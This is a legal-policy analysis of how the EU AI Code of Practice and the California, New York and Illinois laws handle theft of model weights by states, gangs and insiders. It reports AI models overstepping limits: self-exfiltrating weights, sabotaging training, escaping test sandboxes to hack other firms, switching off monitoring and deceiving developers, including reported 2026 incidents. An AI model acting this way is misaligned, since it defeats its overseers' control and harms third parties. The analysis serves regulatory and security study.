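Making security proportionate to risk can even favour planning for states, because a state can pose a greater risk of theft than a criminal gang even if it is less likely to attack. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a gang will try to steal a company's weights this year, and the company's defences would stop 95 per cent of such attempts. The chance that a gang steals the weights is then 2 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a state will try, and the same defences would stop only half of its attempts, the chance that a state steals them is 5 per cent.

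The risk also depends on how much harm a theft would cause. A gang might sell copies to anyone who pays, while a state would probably keep the model to itself. If a theft by a gang would do more than two and a half times as much damage as one by a state, the gang is the greater risk. A theft also has to create a systemic risk, which under the AI Act must significantly affect the EU market. An intelligence service that used a stolen model to attack European power grids would meet that test, but a foreign ministry that used one to summarise diplomatic cables would hardly do so.

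Commitment 6 makes it difficult to leave states out of this calculation, because its requirement that the risk from theft be acceptable isn't limited to particular kinds of thief. In the example, the two chances of theft add up to roughly 7 per cent, and a company that considered only the gang would miss more than two-thirds of that. A company that counted both might still judge the risk acceptable under its own criteria, but Measure 4.1 requires it to justify those criteria and to include a safety margin for the possibility that someone gets around its defences.

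The strongest objection to reading Measure 6.1 to cover states is that no company can reliably stop a determined state. A duty to defeat a billion-dollar operation of the kind RAND calls OC5 might amount to a ban on building the model. A company could reasonably say that drafters who intended such a large duty would have stated it openly, as they did the SL4 duty in March 2025.

It is weaker than it looks, because a signatory can name states as attackers without promising to defeat every operation they could mount. The signatory could write that its security is meant to stop state hackers working at OC4 level, and explain why it doesn't expect an OC5 operation. If it does expect one and can't make the risk acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding with the model. Signatories accepted that they could be barred in this way over any systemic risk, not only one involving states.

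The recital calling for purposive interpretation also favours including them. The Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risk, so it would be odd to read an ambiguous word as excusing companies from considering the most capable thieves. But the recital can only help to interpret words that are in the Code, so it can't easily restore the security level that the drafters removed.

### A company that named only criminals and insiders

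Suppose a company's Security Goal lists only the ten-person gang and insiders. A foreign intelligence service breaks in through a supplier's software and copies the weights of the company's newest model. Did the company breach the Code?

The theft alone doesn't prove that the company was in breach, because Measure 6.1 concerns the attackers a company should have expected, and some attacks are surprises. But suppose the company had forecast dangerous cyber capabilities in its next model, its security team had traced two earlier intrusions to the service behind the theft, and management had left states out of the security goal because preparing for them would have delayed a launch. On the objective reading, the company would have been in breach as soon as it had this evidence and kept the goal unchanged, even if the service had never attacked again.

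A company with a much weaker model, no warnings and no reports of attacks on similar developers probably complied. The hardest case would be a company with one of the world's best models and no sign that any state was interested in it. It probably should have named states, because the value of its model was reason enough to expect them to attack. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that a possible motive doesn't make an attack "expected", and without guidance from the AI Office the outcome would be uncertain.

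The method of attack could change the answer. If the service had bribed one of the company's engineers to copy the weights, the goal would have covered the operation as an insider threat, and the AI Office would then ask whether the company's defences against insiders were good enough.

Even a company with no duty to name states could breach Commitment 6 if it judged the risk of theft acceptable without considering them. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. A record of why the company excluded states would help its defence, because without any record of considering them, it would struggle to show that it had assessed the whole risk.

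After the theft, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, except in exceptional circumstances. It must also reassess its framework if the theft has materially undermined it, which it almost certainly has. Once the company knows who took the weights, it has strong reason to expect the same intelligence service to try to steal the next model. If its Security Goal still lists only criminals and insiders when it submits the next Model Report, the company breaches Measure 6.1 on either reading of "expected", unless it can explain why the service would not return.

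## What California and New York require against theft of model weights

Under the Code, a company that leaves foreign states out of its Security Goal risks the AI Office calling them "expected" attackers. California and New York don't require a Security Goal. Each state's law addresses the theft of weights in a single clause, in the list of topics that a large frontier developer's published framework must cover.

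Section 22757.12(a)(7) of California's Business and Professions Code requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to AGORA's online copy, *California SB 53* (2025). Section 1421(1)(g) of New York's General Business Law uses the same words, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

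### Internal or external parties

Everyone who might steal a model is either inside the company or outside it, so the phrase covers a resentful engineer, a ten-person gang, a rival firm, a foreign intelligence service and perhaps even an AI model working inside the company. The word "parties", which neither state's act defines, also avoids a gap that "persons" might have left. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group, which would exclude a foreign government.

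The Californian clause covers everyone, so it doesn't tell a company which attackers to prepare for. Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We encrypt unreleased weights, restrict access to staff who need it, and monitor our network for unusual transfers." This probably satisfies the clause, because the measures give some protection against both insiders and outsiders. But a reader can't tell whether the company expects its monitoring to catch a careless contractor or an intelligence service. The framework would be far more useful to the reader if the company added that its security should stop criminal groups but probably not foreign states. The clause doesn't require the company to add this.

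### Unreleased weights

The clause covers only "unreleased" weights, and it is unclear whether that includes the weights of a model the company already sells through an app. They could count as unreleased because nobody outside the company has them. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish "the release date of the frontier model", which suggests that a model is released when it launches. On that reading, a company would have to describe how it protects a model's weights before launch but not afterwards, although a thief would gain nearly as much from stealing them a day after launch.

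The first reading fits the text better because SB 53 defines "model weight" as its own term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model. On this reading, the clause applies until the company releases the weights, which is close to the rule in Commitment 6 of the Code.

The clause also lists what the attacker might do. "Transfer" covers copying the weights out of the company. "Modification" covers altering them in place, for instance so that the model obeys anyone who types a secret phrase. Neither word clearly covers an intruder who runs the model on the company's own computers without copying or changing it. The Code covers this under "unauthorised access". The drafters of SB 53 knew the term, because they used it in the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

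That definition limits what California learns about thefts. Developers must report access to the weights, or their modification or removal, only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The amended RAISE Act has the same condition. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as such. An earlier version of SB 53 counted any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing.

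### Describing a defence and keeping to it

A large frontier developer must comply with its framework, so it can't describe good security and then neglect it. But the developer writes that framework itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and prepared for a September hearing, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers had only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

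In the earlier example, a foreign intelligence service breaks in through a supplier's software and copies a company's newest model. Whether the company complied with SB 53 depends on whether it did what its framework described. If it had promised encryption and access limits and had both in place, it complied, even if it had never thought about its suppliers. A company that had promised to vet every supplier but failed to vet this one would have broken its own framework, and so the law, even though its security was probably better.

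Both acts may still set a very low minimum, because they define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document saying that the company takes no precautions would hardly meet that definition, but one describing almost any genuine precaution would, even if the precaution could stop only weak attackers.

New York's clause has the same wording as California's, but the words that introduce it are slightly stricter. In California, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" its security practices. In New York, it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. "Handles" points more clearly to what the company actually does, and the state could cite "in detail" against a framework with as little detail as the three measures quoted above. A company could respond without mentioning an attacker, by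 giving the strength of its encryption and the number of employees with access. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, still says that the two laws require identical frameworks.

California's legislators had considered similar wording. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", including their general cybersecurity practices as well as their protection of unreleased weights. Legislators amended the bill three more times by 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By then they had removed "in specific detail" and narrowed the clause to practices for securing unreleased weights. The committee's September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made to address opposition.

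### The sophisticated attackers in California's vetoed bill

Both legislatures had earlier passed bills that gave more detail about the attackers. California's was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to implement reasonable cybersecurity protections before they began training a model (Section 22603(a)(1)). The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

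The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several means, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Such an adversary typically wants to establish itself inside an organisation's computer systems to take information or disrupt the organisation's work. The definition doesn't mention states, but a foreign intelligence service easily fits it. The Code's ten-person gang might also fit, depending on whether EUR 1 million counts as "significant resources".

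Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 contained a duty to protect the model. Under SB 1047, if the intelligence service had stolen the model, the state could have asked whether the company's defences were reasonable against that kind of attacker. A company that had ignored its suppliers would have had to defend that decision, whatever it had promised in its published documents.

SB 1047 was also stricter than the Code in one respect. It required developers to account for the risks from sophisticated attackers even if they expected none, whereas a signatory to the Code must name foreign states only if they are "expected" attackers. A company with a weak model could still have argued that modest protection was "appropriate", but it would have had to justify that protection against sophisticated attackers as well as unsophisticated ones.

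The bill would also have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail how it would implement the safeguards, and to publish a redacted copy. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively, with enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 sets no such standard for the wording of a framework. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also provides for yearly independent audits, which would have covered the security duty.

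*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the bill's reference to sophisticated attackers. It argued that no defence can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because software and people always have weaknesses. It also argued that the bill would hold AI companies responsible for intrusions that their software vendors had failed to stop, while those vendors disclaim liability in their contracts. It added that the required auditor could give an attacker a way in, because employees would open an email attachment from their own auditor. The post called for legislators to regulate software vendors first.

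Commenters replied, correctly, that under the bill's text a company would break the law by failing to have appropriate protections, and that a successful attack wouldn't be a violation in itself. The post also quotes a version of the bill without the word "reasonable", which is in the version the legislature passed. The writer answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the AI company after any intrusion. That could well happen, because defences that have just failed tend to look inadequate. But any duty of reasonable care carries this risk, and legislators could reduce it by listing the evidence that a company may rely on.

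### New York's June 2025 text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed in June 2025, required large developers to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a model (section 1421(1)(a)). The protocol had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections that, "if successfully implemented", would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access to a model, or misuse of it, that leads to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors" (section 1420(12)(b)).

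The definition used the word "describe", but it also required that the protections described would appropriately reduce the risk from sophisticated actors. A protocol that would keep out amateurs but do almost nothing against a skilled team would not meet it. A company that relied on such a protocol would have deployed its model without the one that section 1421 required, even if it had followed its own document fully.

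The New York text had gaps that SB 1047 did not. SB 1047 required protection from before training began, but the New York duty had to be met only by deployment, so a company could finish training a model and leave it poorly guarded for months while it prepared the launch. The New York text also left "sophisticated actors" undefined. It covered only unauthorised access and misuse that lead to critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it would not have applied to a rival firm that stole a model to copy its writing style.

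The text was even harder to apply to harm done by a thief. If a human other than the developer caused the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the thief's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities and preventable, for example by security measures. A company could have argued that an attack by a state was possible but not probable, much as a signatory of the Code might argue that it was not "expected". That argument would have been less convincing because the definition of a protocol mentioned sophisticated actors.

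The state would have learned more about theft of model weights under this text than under the amended act. A theft would have counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, and the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours.

| Text | Duty concerning theft | Attackers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, § 22603(a)(1) | Implement reasonable and appropriate protections before training | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" |
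| RAISE Act, June 2025 text, §§ 1420(12)(b) and 1421(1)(a) | Before deployment, implement a protocol whose protections would appropriately reduce the risk | "Sophisticated actors" |
| SB 53, § 22757.12(a)(7) | Describe the company's approach and comply with the description | "Internal or external parties" |
| RAISE Act as amended, § 1421(1)(g) | Describe in detail how the company handles security and comply with the description | "Internal or external parties" |

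### How the words disappeared

California dropped the reference to sophisticated attackers after the veto. The July 2025 version of SB 53, which already required a published protocol, referred instead to "internal or external parties". New York kept the reference until S. 8828 replaced it with California's clause.

Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026, and she didn't sign the repeal until 27 March. A duty concerning sophisticated attackers may therefore have been in force in New York for about a week.

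Neither state seems to have published a reason for dropping these words, and the reasons on record are more general. In the part of Newsom's veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and wrote that regulation must keep pace with the technology. He also wrote that California needed safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He did not object there to planning for sophisticated attackers. In New York, Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, and the words were removed along with the rest of the text.

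### Security duty or disclosure

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for a substantive duty before New York amended its law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the group objected that SB 53 sets no "level of sufficiency" for what companies commit to. It argued that a company could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. That probably goes too far, given how SB 53 defines a framework, but a company could come close. The group contrasted SB 53 with the June version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The amended RAISE Act no longer differs from SB 53 in this respect.

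The group's other complaint was that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. If it names foreign states as attackers this year and removes them next year, it must explain the removal, while a company that never named them owes no explanation. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company not to name them at all.

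The case for disclosure comes mainly from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group recommended prioritising "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). In its findings for SB 53, the legislature added that a transparent body of evidence lets policymakers recognise leading safety practices, and that further legislation might be needed later. On this view, the published frameworks show which defences are practical before the state requires any of them.

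This argument has some force when applied to security. If a statute describes a specific attacker, better tools may make the description out of date a year later. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones, so a court would have little settled opinion to rely on when deciding what counts as reasonable protection against an intelligence service. Companies also have a commercial reason to protect weights that were expensive to train.

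But companies have a commercial reason to prevent only part of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost a company $100 million in lost business and cause $1 billion of damage to other people. A new defence costs $20 million and would cut the chance of theft from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. It would save the company an expected $10 million and everyone else an expected $100 million. The company therefore has no financial reason to buy it unless it expects to pay for the damage to others.

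Publication does little to close that gap. Customers can compare two models' answers, but they can't see whether a company's access controls work, and a theft would hurt most of them no more than anyone else. The company can also redact the details that would let an expert judge its security, sometimes for good reason. The critics therefore have the better argument on theft. A duty like the one in New York's June text would have left courts with hard questions about sophisticated attackers, but a company couldn't have avoided those questions by writing a vaguer document.

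The expert group's own report also partly supports the critics. It says that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that outsiders need to verify what companies claim, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation also reports that Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

### Standards and best practices

An external standard could specify attackers that the acts do not. Under section 22757.12(a)(1), a Californian framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's section 1421(1)(a) has the same wording except for a hyphen and the introductory words, and neither provision names a standard.

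The likely candidates include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI; NIST AI 800-1, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the misuse of powerful models; and RAND's security levels. RAND's levels would give a company specific attackers to defend against, but RAND doesn't claim they are a complete standard, and a company could deny that they reflect an industry consensus.

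Even if a standard asked for named attackers, this clause alone wouldn't require a company to follow it. "Describe how" you approach incorporating standards can mean "explain which ones you use and why". A company could write that it had reviewed the available standards, found none suited to protecting weights and adopted none. One could argue that a company must incorporate at least one standard to describe how it does so, and this argument is a little stronger in New York, where the company must say how it "handles" the matter. Even then, the clause doesn't specify which standard to choose or how much of it to adopt.

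Other parts of SB 53 support the weaker reading. When legislators wanted an outside text to have legal force, they wrote a procedure for it. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow that document but fails to meet it violates SB 53. The act has no such procedure for the security of weights. Its part on transparency reports also says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match industry best practice. New York left that sentence out but did not replace it with a requirement.

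The standards clause can matter if a company's framework commits it to a specific standard. A framework that says "We consult RAND's work when we design our security" commits the company only to consulting that work. If the framework instead says that the weights of the company's most capable model meet RAND's Security Level 3, the benchmark for stopping the ten-person gang, then the company's legal duty to comply with its framework covers that benchmark. A signatory of the EU Code could likewise take on a legal duty to defend against the attackers its European Security Goal covers by writing that goal into its Californian framework.

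### Illinois

Illinois has copied this approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the bill as it stood before final passage, repeats the weights clause word for word in item (7) of its list of framework topics, including the phrase "internal or external parties". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that developers must set out their "approach" to such topics, including standards and the protection of unreleased weights. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match industry best practice. The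 law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

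## Employees, infiltrators and AI models as attackers

The Code is more specific about insiders than the state laws, whose phrase "internal or external parties" treats everyone inside a company alike. The Code's glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources, and also includes accidental leakage of a model. Measure 6.1 requires the Security Goal to cover insider threats, so a signatory can't plan only for outside hackers.

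The glossary's examples are senior management, a senior member of the research team, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out (self-exfiltration). The class also covers accidental leakage, such as an engineer uploading the weights to a public folder by mistake.

The term "AI models" includes models made by other companies. Elsewhere in the Code, "model" means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but the glossary widens it to all models when "AI" comes before it. If a signatory's engineers use another firm's small coding assistant, and it can reach the servers that hold the weights, the assistant is a potential insider even though it is far too weak for the Code to regulate.

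Outside testers can also pose an insider threat. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, but signatories must still run background checks on any evaluators who could reach the weights.

### How strong an insider

The Code specifies a headcount, budget and time limit for the outside group, but not for insiders. A company could use this gap to justify planning only for a resentful junior employee, while the AI Office could use it to ask about a head of research funded by a foreign government.

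The company's version is hard to reconcile with the glossary. The examples follow "e.g.", so a signatory need not discuss each one, but a goal that left out senior staff would cover only some of the attackers that Measure 6.1 requires it to cover. A signatory therefore has to plan for an attacker who has wide access and perhaps the authority to expand it.

The text gives less support to the AI Office's version. RAND grouped insiders with the ten-person gang and assumed that they would have fewer resources. The Code kept neither the grouping nor the assumption, so its definition does not exclude a rich insider. But the third draft had put human and AI insiders under the same SL3 minimum as criminal gangs, and nothing suggests that the drafters later meant to make insiders the most demanding class. RAND's insider, who has good access and modest funds, is probably the best guide to what a signatory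 must assume.

The number of people with access may matter more than how well funded any of them is. If 200 employees can copy the weights, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning hostile in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. With 20 employees, it is about 10 per cent. Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to limit the number of people with the least restricted access, and gives insider threats as a reason.

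A senior manager is harder to defend against, because he can order an engineer to give him access. RAND's SL3 benchmark addresses this by requiring several people to approve sensitive operations. Appendix 4 doesn't list that measure, but its list is only a minimum, and a company that has named its own managers as possible attackers would struggle to justify letting one of them act alone.

### The four objectives in Appendix 4.4

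Appendix 4.4 sets four objectives for protection against insiders, each with a listed measure.

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from insiders trying to gain work-related access | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access |
| Make people aware of insider threats | Training on recognising and reporting them |
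| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |

The last objective means that insider threats include more than theft, such as an employee corrupting the training data so that the finished model obeys a secret instruction.

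Signatories rely on the general protections for unreleased weights to guard against accidents, since none of the four measures is aimed mainly at them. One such protection is an alert when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device.

The Code's wording is also weaker for risks from models than for some other risks. Appendix 4.2 calls for "prevention" of unauthorised copying, while Appendix 4.4 calls only for "reduction" of the risk of self-exfiltration. A signatory can meet that objective with some risk remaining, but Commitment 6 requires that risk to be acceptable.

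### An engineer who works for a foreign service

Insiders under the Code include an engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service, but it is less clear how much help from that service a signatory must plan for.

If the service recruits him three years after he joined the company, he will have passed his background check honestly. The check in Appendix 4.4 is aimed at people who are still trying to gain access, so the company depends on colleagues noticing something, on limits to what he can do alone, and on the "periodic personnel integrity testing" in Appendix 4.5, which the Code does not explain.

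These may not be enough. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to an adversary state and concealed it for decades. An AI company is unlikely to be better than the FBI at finding spies among its staff.

If the engineer uses his work access to copy the weights himself, the operation is an insider attack. The classification is less clear if he only hands over his password and a hundred state hackers do the rest. Appendix 4.3 lists "compromised accounts" separately from insider threats, which suggests that outsiders using an employee's account are still outsiders, though one could argue that access to sensitive resources makes them insiders. If they are still outsiders, a signatory that had named only gangs and insiders must plan for the engineer's betrayal but not for everything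 a state could do with his password.

That limit may not last long, because the service becomes an "expected" attacker once the company discovers that the service has recruited one of the engineers.

### A model that acts on its own

Each time a company improves its model, the model becomes a stronger potential attacker, because it may be better at escaping by itself. The expected capabilities that a signatory must consider under Measure 6.1 therefore affect both how strong this attacker is and how much a thief would want the model.

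It is hard to call a model "hostile" when we may not be able to establish what it intended, or whether it intended anything. The Code largely avoids this problem by listing self-exfiltration as an example of a hostile operation, and Appendix 4.4 adds sabotage by models. So the AI Office shouldn't need to prove a motive if a model copies its weights to an outside server.

The glossary's definition of exfiltration also covers a model's "associated assets", so a signatory may have to protect unreleased training methods, as well as weights, from its own models.

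In a memo for the research organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo and colleagues found that American definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". But most of the definitions refer to "a person", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk from models with privileged access is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They cite research in which models attempted sabotage or tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, but caution that a model that does this in an adversarial test won't necessarily do it in ordinary use.

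The comparison is useful for deciding what a model should have access to, but "indistinguishable" is an overstatement. A company can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point to see how often it misbehaves, which it can't do with an engineer. But one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face (Tech Policy Press), and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August, which covered safeguards against "physical, human and AI-related risks" (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents, some of which it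 had learned of from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The Code distinguishes between kinds of escape from a test. Suppose a model escapes the test environment while a company is testing its hacking skills against a practice target. If the model copies its own weights to an outside server, the company's security has failed against an attacker that the Security Goal had to include.

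If the model instead breaks into another firm's servers and its weights stay where they were, the break-in is probably not a failure to meet the Security Goal, though this case is less clear. The definition of insider threats doesn't require the victim to be the developer. But the Security Goal serves Commitment 6, which covers the release, theft and unauthorised use of the signatory's own models and doesn't protect other firms' servers. The break-in is still a strong reason to doubt the developer's sandboxes, because a model that can reach another firm's servers may also be able to reach its own weights.

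The Code deals with the harm to the other firm mainly through its rules on systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company must also report the incident within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company could reasonably argue that the operation wasn't hostile to the practice target because it had told the model to hack, just as a tester hired to break into a company's offices isn't a burglar. That argument doesn't cover a target the company never authorised. Signatories have another reason for care under Appendix 3.4, because evaluation teams may need versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, and signatories must adopt security measures that suit this extra access.

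### Whether a model can be an "internal party"

If a model can be an "internal party", the frameworks that California and New York require must also cover a model that exfiltrates its own weights.

Neither act defines "party". A model is plainly not a "person" in New York, where *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) separately defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system. Arguably, the drafters chose "parties" because they wanted a wider word than "person", one that can include a machine. The idea is familiar in security work. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an insider as a person who betrays trust and suggests that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

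A court would probably conclude that a model is not a party, because the rest of the statutory text favours the narrower reading. Both acts use "third parties" for the outside people or organisations that assess a developer's models. When the legislators meant a model, they wrote "a frontier model", as in the clauses about models evading control and deceiving their developers.

It might still find a party behind the model. If an engineer tells an AI agent to back up some files and the agent copies the weights to a public server, the engineer has arguably made an unauthorised transfer with a faulty tool. If the agent was doing unrelated work and nobody had asked it to copy anything, an internal party would be much harder to identify.

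### Risks from a company's internal use of its models

California and New York cover part of this gap with a separate duty. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (section 22757.12(a)(10)). New York's section 1421(1)(j) has the same wording (Public.Law).

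The duty to address models that get around oversight is the closest that either SB 53 or the RAISE Act comes to naming a particular attacker. A large developer can leave foreign states out of its framework, but the framework would be incomplete if it didn't address this possibility. The duty still sets no minimum defence. The Code lists sandboxes and requires developers who don't use them to adopt an equivalent, while a developer covered by SB 53 can describe whatever approach it takes.

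The duty also applies only to catastrophic risk. Suppose a company uses a model to write software, and the model switches off a monitoring tool that was slowing it down. The framework need not address this unless it could foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe. It must address the risk that the same model evades the company's control and attacks hospitals.

Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, and are exempt from public records requests. New York requires them every three months, according to Morrison Foerster.

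The rules on reporting incidents are in one respect stricter about models than about people. If an employee steals the weights, the clause on theft applies only if the theft results in death or injury. But a model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, provided that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

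Deception doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skills is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception probably wouldn't cover a model that also deceived its developer's monitors during the test. But if the model broke into another firm's systems without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer might have nothing to report under either act unless the damage was enormous.

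New York's June 2025 text would have been more likely to cover that break-in. According to Counsel Stack, it defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of model weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The definition that replaced it contains neither phrase.

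## People who misuse a model to cause harm

A signatory to the Code could name foreign states, criminal gangs and its own head of research in its Security Goal without mentioning a single person who might use its model to plan an attack. The goal serves Commitment 6, which covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access but not misuse. A man who pays for an account and asks the model to help him build a weapon has stolen nothing. (A banned customer who returns under a false name has arguably gained unauthorised access, but the measures in Appendix 4 protect networks and weights, not sign-up pages.)

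Commitment 5 of the EU Code requires "safety mitigations", such as refusals and filters, against people who misuse a model, but it has no counterpart to the Security Goal. The Code specifies a team size and budget for outside thieves but not for misusers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't describe misusers at all. None of the three therefore sets a minimum for how capable a misuser developers must defend against, although the Code indirectly limits what a signatory can choose.

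### From scenario to safeguard

Measure 2.2 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to write "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. The Code defines such a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", so it needn't include a person who causes the harm, for example if a model escapes its developer's control. A scenario about a weapon nearly always needs someone to build the weapon, and the signatory decides who that is.

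Signatories can draw on Appendix 1.3.3, which lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model" among possible sources of systemic risk. One of these can be high while another is low. For example, thousands of people might be curious about a dangerous question, a few hundred might have the skill to use the answer, and perhaps only two or three of those would want to hurt anyone.

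Signatories cannot ignore malicious actors when identifying risks from weapons and cyberattacks, where such actors matter most. Appendix 1.3 applies to all risk identification under Commitment 2, including writing scenarios. This holds even if a company reads Measure 2.1 as applying the list only to risks the company compiles itself, and not to the weapons and cyberattack risks that Appendix 1.4 adds automatically. But Appendix 1.3 lists its entries only as "potential" sources, so a signatory can consider an attacker and then decide that he adds little risk.

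The AI Office can also influence the choice, because when signatories compile their risks, they must take into account relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes. If the Office warned that well-funded groups were seeking help from AI models, a signatory would have to consider the warning but could still leave such groups out of its scenarios.

The scenarios affect how hard the company tests its model. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the "model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by giving it better tools, more computing time or further training. If the scenario involves a team with machine-learning engineers, the testers need comparable skills.

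A company can't use this rule to justify amateur-level testing by writing scenarios about amateurs, because Appendix 3.2 separately requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation in every case. Assuming a weak misuser therefore distorts the measurement of whom the model would help more than the measurement of what it can do.

The last step is Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of pressure but doesn't specify who applies it. A filter that stops a teenager for an afternoon might still fail against a professional who works on it for three weeks. Since the safeguards are meant to keep systemic risk acceptable, "sufficiently" has to mean robust enough against the attackers in the company's own risk assessment. If that assessment leaves out professionals, the company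 has no particular reason to test its safeguards against weeks of skilled attack.

Signatories must also take their release strategy into account. If anyone can download a model, one skilled person can train away its refusals and post the result for any novice to use. So the distinction between skilled and unskilled misusers matters much less for such a model, at least when the company is testing the model's refusals.

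### Whether a company can plan only for novices

Appendix 1.4 probably forbids a signatory from limiting its scenarios about biological weapons to people who have an ordinary account and no scientific training, though Measure 2.2 doesn't expressly forbid this.

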